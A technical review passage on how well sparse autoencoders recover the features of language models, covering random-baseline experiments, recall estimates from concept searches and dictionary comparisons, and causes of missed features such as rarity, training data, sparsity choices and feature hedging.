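Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as recovered if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of less than 37 degrees.

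This threshold is well above chance, since 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions would give a typical feature a best match of about 0.35. But the choice of threshold affects which mistakes count. Suppose a latent has merged two features equally, like the latent for "short" that had absorbed "starts with S". Its direction is a + b and its cosine similarity with each feature is 0.71, so it counts as capturing both features at a threshold of 0.7 but neither at 0.8. If it contains only 70% as much of b as of a, its similarity with a is 0.82, and it passes the 0.8 threshold as a clean match for a.

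Matching directions also doesn't measure when a latent fires. In the absorption example, the main "starts with S" latent has exactly the right direction but doesn't fire on "short", so its recovery score is perfect despite its imperfect sensitivity.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200), yet they still explained between 67% and 73% of the variance of the activation vectors. This is possible because 3,200 directions are so crowded in 100 dimensions that an SAE can approximate an activation vector by combining directions that don't match the true features.

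With realistic feature frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common. SAEs can therefore explain the same share of the variance while differing about sixfold in recall. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but their recall can't be inferred from that figure either.

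Weighting each feature by how often it appears changes the results. With the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% of features account for half of all appearances, the most common 9% for 59%, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If each SAE had found exactly the most common features, the three weaker types would have captured more than half of the features active in a typical vector, and TopK nearly all of them. The unweighted figures are the relevant ones for finding rare and dangerous features.

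### SAEs with random parts

In the second half of the study, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the standard tests on real language models would notice if an SAE had failed to find the right directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and prevented parts of some of them from learning:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
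- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights mostly determine when a latent fires, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.

For interpretability, the researchers ran a detection test on 200 latents from each SAE. The best of the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores on three other kinds of test, for BatchTopK SAEs, were:

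| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing figures are accuracies at classifying texts by topics such as language or profession. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

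The study's main claim is that random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder came closest in probing and the soft-frozen decoder came closest in editing, but each did clearly worse on the other test. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

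The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a very strong match. Huben thought 0.6 was enough for a latent to classify the Othello board almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starting points, but this only rules out matches that pass their strict threshold. When they raised the decoder's minimum similarity to its starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, the probing and editing scores fell only slightly.

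The completely frozen parts are a cleaner comparison, and they did worse. Only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability. In an earlier experiment on GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse at editing than SAEs trained on the task, but about as well as SAEs trained on web text.

Some of the scores are close because the test is weak. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an SAE that changes nothing should get about 0.5. On the open model Llama 3 8B, one of the frozen SAEs failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance. It still scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so the test could hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one at that layer.

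The experiment shows that a dictionary can score about 0.87 for interpretability even when its directions stay close to random ones, so such a score is poor evidence that the dictionary has found the model's features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each test.

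Chanin reached a similar conclusion by running standard tests on 35 SAEs trained on artificial features. The average cosine similarity between latents and their matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In a probing test with 16 latents, almost all of these SAEs were over 99% accurate, so the results did not separate the better SAEs from the worse. In a test of how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary made from the true features.

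### How closely artificial features resemble a language model

The features in Chanin's test came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark designed to be more realistic than a set of independent random directions. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of them belong to trees, in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Many features are also correlated, and some are far more common than others. On average, 34 are active at once.

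They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect the feature it matched best. Linear probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. As in real language models, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

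These scores are averages over latents, so they are closer to dictionary precision than to dictionary recall. An SAE with 4,096 latents can give at most a quarter of the 16,384 features a latent of their own, so it could score perfectly on the benchmark with a recall of only 25%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are features.

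Like Korznikov and colleagues, they found that good reconstruction does not imply good recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but were poor at recovering features. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

The best design differed between the two studies. Matryoshka came first on *SynthSAEBench*, which did not include TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four types on the same benchmark, TopK was the best and Matryoshka the worst. With 20 latents active, the average best match between true features and latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The studies used different training settings and measures, which may have affected the rankings.

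Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless dismissed TopK's lead in their first experiment as an artifact of the simple set-up, because frozen TopK SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones on Gemma. This argument is weak because it relies on the same tests that, according to the study, cannot detect whether an SAE has found the right features. TopK also led on correlated features, which suggests that its lead does not depend on the features being independent.

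They also argued that a more realistic set-up would only make the task harder. Correlations and hierarchies between features do make it harder, since they are known to cause errors such as absorption. But real features may be easier to separate in one respect, because the features in the 100-dimensional test were unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.35. The figure for *SynthSAEBench* is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to reach even that level of crowding.

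Both benchmarks assume that every feature is a direction, which may be false for some features of a language model. SAEs fail even though this assumption suits them well, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that much of the problem lies in the SAEs themselves. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how correlated and crowded they are, so nobody can set these values correctly in an artificial model.

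A recall of 7–9% on artificial features is therefore not an estimate of recall in any language model. The tendency to find common features first is more likely to carry over, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet tended to appear only in wider dictionaries.

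## Estimating recall in language models

Dictionary recall is the fraction of a model's features that the dictionary captures, and nobody knows the full set of features in a language model. Researchers have therefore used indirect measures, such as listing concepts and looking for a latent for each, testing whether a few latents can solve tasks with known answers, or comparing the latents of one dictionary with those of another.

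### Searching for named concepts

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know, for example, whether their Claude dictionaries had a latent for every major city. They searched for a concept in three steps:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had Sonnet describe each one from the texts on which it fired.
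3. A person read the five descriptions and decided whether any of them picked out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to.

The last step is fairly strict. A description like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, and one that included "especially Richard Feynman" would only just pass.

In the 34M dictionary, this search found latents for about 60% of the 32 London boroughs. Claude could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the search found no latent for the other 13 or so boroughs. The search may have missed some latents, such as one for Croydon that ranked sixth in strength, fired on an earlier token, or had a description that mentioned only south London. The search can also count a latent that fails to fire on most other texts about its borough, because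 it tests each latent on a single phrase.

The same team then asked what decides whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four families (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Concepts with common names nearly always had a latent, and those with very rare names almost never did. For each of the three dictionaries, the chance of a concept having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by N, the curves of this chance against frequency roughly coincided.

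With the shares of dead latents that they reported, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Dictionary | Alive latents | Even chance of a latent at slightly under |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | 970 mentions per billion tokens |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 370 mentions per billion tokens |
| 34M | 12 million | 83 mentions per billion tokens |

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare for the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a latent for it would take on the order of a billion alive latents. If 65% of latents were still dead, the dictionary would need a width of about 2.9 billion. If a concept must also appear some fixed number of times in the training text for an SAE to learn it, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the concept's rarity. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training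 steps, so it would rise by a factor of about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000.

The researchers speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in a collection often has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N alive latents covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

A safety team could in principle use this rule to estimate recall for its own list by counting mentions, without examining any latents, but only for concepts with a name to count. The researchers chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and even so their count for the element lead included other uses of the word. Nerve agents have many names, and a text can be about deception without containing any particular word. It is also unclear whether the SAE's training data or Claude's matters. The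 two closely resembled each other, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE's training text contained too little of it or because Claude itself represents it weakly.

The search also counts only dedicated latents, but several broader latents can jointly specify a concept, as in the New York City example. The 60% figure could therefore understate how many boroughs the dictionary can distinguish. One could test this by training a probe for each borough on the SAE's reconstructions and checking whether it works as well as one trained on the original activation vectors.

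### Dark matter

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah used a similar comparison to estimate how much the Claude dictionaries were missing. The largest dictionary had 13 million latents by his count, including latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had latents. That would be at least 1.3 billion features, so the dictionary's recall would be at most 1% if every feature counts equally.

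These features would also be rare. If a neighbourhood is just common enough to get a latent, a coffee shop mentioned a hundredth as often needs a dictionary a hundred times as large. Olah called such features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. He compared SAEs to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and reveals fainter ones as it improves. He thought the faintest features might stay out of reach unless someone found a far more efficient method.

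The weakest step in this estimate is inferring features from facts. Claude can represent the fact that a café is on a certain corner without a feature for that café, by combining features for the street, the neighbourhood and coffee. The hundredfold figure is better read as an estimate of how many things Claude has information about, and it is an open question how many of them have their own direction.

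Researchers can measure the combined effect of what an SAE misses by replacing a model's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and testing how well the model still predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports OpenAI's test of this at one layer of GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million latents. Only 7% of the latents were dead, so the SAE had more alive latents than the largest Claude dictionary despite being half as wide. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

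A more common metric gives the same experiment a score of 98.2%. It compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation vector to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Neither number measures recall, because both include errors from features the SAE found but reconstructed inaccurately. Both are also averages over ordinary text, so a missing feature that matters once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on them.

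### Tasks with known answers

Gao and colleagues also tested for particular features that they expected a good SAE to find. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, they tried every latent in turn, fitted the best possible classifier that used only that latent, and kept the lowest error:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(w z_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\big)\big]$$

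Here y is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not, zᵢ is the value of latent i, and σ turns the weighted value into a probability. The researchers called this measure the probe loss. On a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, it is about 0.69 for a useless latent and 0 for a perfect one.

On the small model GPT-2, wider dictionaries generally scored better, and the best latents scored much better than the best single entries of the activation vector. On GPT-4, the score improved throughout the SAE's training, although the labels were not used in training. This is good evidence that SAEs learn some concepts people care about without supervision.

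The test is lenient in two ways. It uses each latent's value before the TopK rule sets most of them to zero, so a latent can score well on texts where it never fires. It also picks the best of many candidates. GPT-2's activation vector has 768 entries and the SAEs had thousands of latents or more, so part of their advantage may come from having more chances to match. A deeper limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the choice of tasks makes strong assumptions about "what kinds of features are natural". Bloom had made the same objection to the Othello experiment.

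*SAEBench* includes a similar test, a k-sparse probe that uses the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. On the Gemma 2 2B model, all the SAEs clearly beat probes on the same number of raw activation entries, which scored 0.65. But the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range and did little to distinguish designs, widths or sparsities. The results for a much smaller language model, Pythia-160M, followed different patterns. The benchmark's developers suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions only weakly, in which case a low score would not indicate a flaw in the SAE.

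These scores are average accuracies, which aren't enough to determine recall. In Chanin's audit, the Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.763 over 113 tasks with one latent per task. Half the tasks could have had an accuracy of 0.98 and the other half 0.55, or all of them could have been near 0.76. If a latent needs an accuracy of 0.9 to count as capturing a concept, recall on the list would be 50% in the first case and zero in the second. Publishing the score for every task would let readers calculate recall.

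Chanin also measured how much the scores change for reasons unrelated to the dictionary by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. In the version with five datasets and one latent, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between fully trained SAEs and those with frozen random decoders. In the version with 113 datasets, the threshold was only 0.004, and this version was the most reliable test in the audit.

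Even that version did not reliably detect small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured only reconstruction. The five-dataset probing test with one latent ranked a different variant best in each of the three training runs. Two other tests in the suite remove groups of latents and check what a classifier can no longer do. When they removed 500 latents, their scores got worse as training went on, and Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

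In an experiment with artificial features, Chanin probed for each feature with a single latent. For the 4,096 most common features, as many as the SAEs had room for, the rank correlation between the probing score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones was 0.70. For rarer features it was 0.01. He included the rarer features as a control, and a sound test should give this result. A probing benchmark can therefore tell good dictionaries from bad ones only on features common enough for an SAE of that width to learn. Public datasets of labelled text tend to be about common things, so a list of dangerous specialised topics could give a very different result.

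### Seven of twenty-two

Comparing two dictionaries requires no separate list of concepts, because the latents of one can serve as the list for the other. Huben tried this with the safety-related latents that Anthropic published for its smallest and largest Claude dictionaries. He took 22 from the 1M dictionary and, for each, looked for a related latent among those published for the 34M dictionary.

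Huben found counterparts for seven. A latent for discussions of biological weapons had an obvious counterpart, and a latent for villainous plots to take over the world roughly matched one for the desire to seize power. He found no match for several others, including those for phishing, betrayal, uranium enrichment and secret surveillance. The larger dictionary had many more latents, yet it seemed to have lost two thirds of the ones he looked for. Huben took this as support for his worry about luck in training, and added that SAEs might even be "predisposed against finding" a feature that matters.

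A reader replied that the published lists were not exhaustive, and offered 80% odds that someone with full access to the 34M dictionary would find latents for at least some of the missing ones. Huben thought this plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the latents. The lists contained matched pairs, which did not look like the result of checking latents at random.

The reply seems right. Huben could compare only the published selections, so seven of 22 is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

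The frequency rule also counts against Huben's reading. A concept common enough to have a latent in the 1M dictionary is probably well above the threshold for the 34M dictionary, which is about 12 times lower. The 34M dictionary may still have the latent for phishing, or several narrower latents may have replaced it. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest of these dictionaries, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

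### Adding latents from a wider dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared whole dictionaries instead of published selections. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and developed a method called stitching, which adds one latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rises, the narrower SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

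Trying every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its best match in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Latents below this threshold tended to reduce the error. Between the two narrowest SAEs, 657 of the wider one's 1,536 latents were novel. If the wider dictionary is used as the reference list of features, the narrower one has a recall of about 57%.

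One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrower SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, and the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher. The narrower SAE therefore lacked at least some of the information this latent captures.

Stitching can prove that a dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete, because the wider SAE is also incomplete and the comparison cannot detect a feature that both SAEs lack.

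### Training the same SAE twice

Two SAEs can differ even if they have the same width and are trained on the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

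TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Those with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The overlap fell with dictionary width and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the older ReLU design, and earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs had found over 90% overlap.

Some unshared latents were interpretable. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but one unshared latent, which fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to have a match.

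This disagreement gives a rough upper bound on recall. Of every 100 latents in each of the nine SAEs, 65 have a match elsewhere and 35 do not. If all the matched latents and half of the unmatched ones are real features, each SAE has found 82.5 features per 100 latents. Together the nine have found at least 65 + 9 × 17.5 = 222.5, so a single SAE has at most 37% of the features they found between them. If all the unmatched latents are real, the upper bound is 26%. Features that none of the nine found would lower it further.

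### Why agreement is not recall

The overlap itself would estimate recall only if every feature were equally easy to find, and some are easier to find than others. Biologists make a similar assumption when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If 42% do, and every fish is equally easy to catch, the first catch probably contained about 42% of all the fish.

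Imagine a model with 1,000 features, of which 100 are common and 900 are rare:

| | Features | Chance that one SAE finds each | Found by one SAE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| Rare | 900 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 180 | 90 |

Each SAE finds half of the features that the other finds, but has a recall of only 18%. If neither SAE could find any rare features, agreement would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 9%. In Othello, Huben's ten SAEs repeatedly found the same few simple features and missed nearly all the others.

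Agreement can also be lower than recall. Two SAEs might each find all 1,000 features and add 1,000 latents that match nothing in the model. They would then agree on half of their latents despite perfect recall. An overlap of 30% or 42% is therefore compatible with almost any recall. To narrow the range, one would also need to know how many latents are real and which features both SAEs tend to miss.

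Agreement does reveal something that the usual scores do not. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of data and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
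| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-latent probing were close to the results with 500 million. Two BatchTopK dictionaries can therefore score similarly on these tests while sharing only one latent in 50. The latents were still somewhat related, since the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of them, but most partners were only loosely similar. In two of the three published example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which would make agreement easier.

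Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it as the dataset grows. One condition is that all optimal solutions use the same latents. Otherwise, two SAEs could both train perfectly on unlimited data and still learn different latents.

### Whether there is a fixed set to recall

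Measuring recall assumes that a set of features exists before anyone trains an SAE. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical if the set is unique and complete and its features don't break down into smaller ones. Stitching had shown that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. The team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to test whether the latents of wide dictionaries break down further.

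This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and rebuilt the directions of 49,152 ordinary latents, using about four of its own for each. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they left out much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

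If the model represents Einstein as a combination of other features, a dictionary that has all of those features but no Einstein latent is missing nothing, and the count of novel latents in a wider SAE overstates what the narrower one lacks. If the model represents Einstein as a single unit, the Einstein latent is a real discovery. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical features exist, and advised trying several widths and using whichever suits the task.

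Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start instead from the assumption that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms. They prove that if the atoms occur in every combination and with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can rebuild all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents would sometimes need at least 2K active latents.

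The coloured shapes from Smith's essay help explain why. A single latent for "blue square" reduces the number of active latents by one only if blue and square always occur in the same proportions. If some inputs are strongly blue but only slightly square, that latent cannot reconstruct them alone, and separate latents for colour and shape are better.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so a second theorem matters more for recall. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary with m latents and the right sparsity recovers atom i if

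$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. Larger dictionaries leave less in this tail, so they are certain to recover more atoms, starting with the most common.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall off as 1/i², the tail is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m. With a constant of 1, that would be about 100 atoms for 10,000 latents and 1,000 for a million. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and fall off as 1/i, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

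Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the latents at a width of 4,096 had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE. Huben's tally also compared a smaller dictionary with a larger one, but it didn't include every latent. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method, mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%.

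The theory also predicts that general latents that disappear as a dictionary grows should return once it is large enough. This happened for words starting with "a". The best latent at a width of 512 caught 96% of the words starting with "ab". At 2,048 it caught 24%, because a separate latent had taken over most of them, and at 131,072 it caught 95%. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest, so it may have been caused by too tight a limit on active latents.

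These results are the best evidence so far that SAEs converge on something stable, but they come from embedding models. Peng and colleagues propose testing the internal activations of language models next, where Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew. The stable latents also tended to be the common ones, so the results don't show whether rare features form a fixed set.

The two views may be partly compatible. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small regions of activation space that stay the same. Two SAEs might represent the same plane with latents along different axes. One could then ask whether a dictionary covers the plane, but there would be no single answer to which latents within it are missing.

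A team that wants to detect nerve agents does not need to answer this question, because it can collect texts about nerve agents and test any group of latents on them. The answer does matter to a team that hopes to find unknown dangers by checking every feature. If the same activations can be divided in many equally good ways, checking one complete dictionary would cover only one of those divisions, and a danger represented by a single latent in one dictionary could be spread over dozens of harmless-looking latents in another.

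## Why important features are missed and what can be done

Nobody can list every feature that a dictionary lacks. But a researcher who notices that a particular concept has no latent can often find out why, because the possible causes produce different symptoms. The cause determines which remedy is likely to work.

### Rare features

The most general cause is the loss itself. Suppose a feature is present on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, and its direction has length one and is at right angles to all the others. If no latent captures it, the squared error on each of those tokens rises by a². If a latent captures it and fires at strength s, the feature adds (a − s)² + λs instead. This is lowest when s = a − λ/2, and the latent then reduces the average loss by

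$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

Here are two features, with λ = 0.1:

| Feature | Share of tokens | Strength | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.0090 |
| Nerve agents | 1 in 10 million | 3 | 0.00000087 |

If the SAE has room for one more latent, training will favour a comma feature over a nerve-agent feature, because the comma feature reduces the loss about 10,000 times as much. The nerve-agent feature would need a strength of about 300 to match that reduction, however dangerous nerve agents are. In practice, a rare feature only has to reduce the loss by more than the least useful latent in the dictionary does, which is why wider dictionaries capture rarer concepts.

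Rarity is the likely cause if the concept seldom occurs in the training text and a wider SAE trained on the same text has a latent for it. In the bird photographs that Klotz and colleagues used, very few birds have purple underparts, and none of the four photographs that their method retrieved for this attribute showed it. They concluded that the SAE had seen too few examples to learn a latent. High reconstruction error on texts about the concept also suggests rarity. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that, in language models, reconstruction error is lower for common short token sequences than for rare ones.

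### Training text that lacks the concept

A concept can be common in a model's everyday use but rare in the text used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude on text with no conversations in Claude's chat format and no images. Some latents still responded to relevant images, so an SAE's latents can respond to kinds of input that were missing from its training text.

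A 2024 post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with a direction that an SAE ought to find. Earlier research had linked one direction in a chat model's activations to refusing harmful requests. This direction is the average activation vector for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. The experiment used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model, and two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, one trained on 400 million tokens of general web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations.

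The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to harm in general, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the chat latent responded to the end of a harmful request. The web-text SAE also explained less of the variance on conversations (75%, compared with 81% for the chat SAE). A gap like this suggests that the training text may be why a feature was missed.

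The SAE's training text mattered more than whether it was trained on the chat model or on the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. The experiment covered only one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model version and text, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

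### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers also have to choose L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that a bad choice can damage the whole dictionary. They generated activation vectors from 50 features with known correlations, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

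Setting L0 too low causes latents to mix features, because a mixed latent can partly reconstruct several features at once. With five latents active, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the correct solution, and lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough for training to move it away.

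The mixtures can also include negative amounts of features that seldom occur together. For instance, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature. Such latents are poor detectors, and a feature that appears only as a component of them has no latent of its own.

One sign of a wrong L0 is that the decoder directions resemble each other more than they should. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probing with small groups of latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200, but many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

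The remedy is to train several SAEs and compare them, which multiplies the compute required. The measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one, because it sometimes changes little over a wide range of L0. Starting training with a high L0 and lowering it is safer than starting low, since the SAEs that started too low never fully recovered. However, a higher L0 gives people more active latents to read on each token, and it made rare latents less sensitive in the GPT-2 experiments by Huang and colleagues. There may also be no single right L0, since at 750 some of the Gemma latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

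### Merged and split features

A narrow SAE can merge features even with a sensible L0, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The paper demonstrates it with a single latent and two features, labelled here "chemistry" and "nerve agents". Chemistry was present in 25% of the activation vectors, and nerve agents in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent learned the chemistry direction plus about a quarter as much of the nerve-agent direction.

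Training favors a latent that mixes chemistry with nerve agents because the mixture lowers the squared error. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for chemistry alone leaves an average error of 0.050, while the best mixture leaves about 0.038. The mixed latent fires at a strength of about 0.97 on ordinary chemistry and 1.20 on nerve agents. Someone who named it after its strongest firings would call it a nerve-agent latent, though only 20% of its firings involve nerve agents. They would then wrongly conclude that the dictionary had separated nerve agents from chemistry.

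To detect hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose some of the new one's. In one SAE, the old latent that lost the most of the direction of a new latent for style sheets in web pages was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

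Hedging comes from reconstruction error and gets worse as SAEs get narrower, while absorption gets worse as they get wider.

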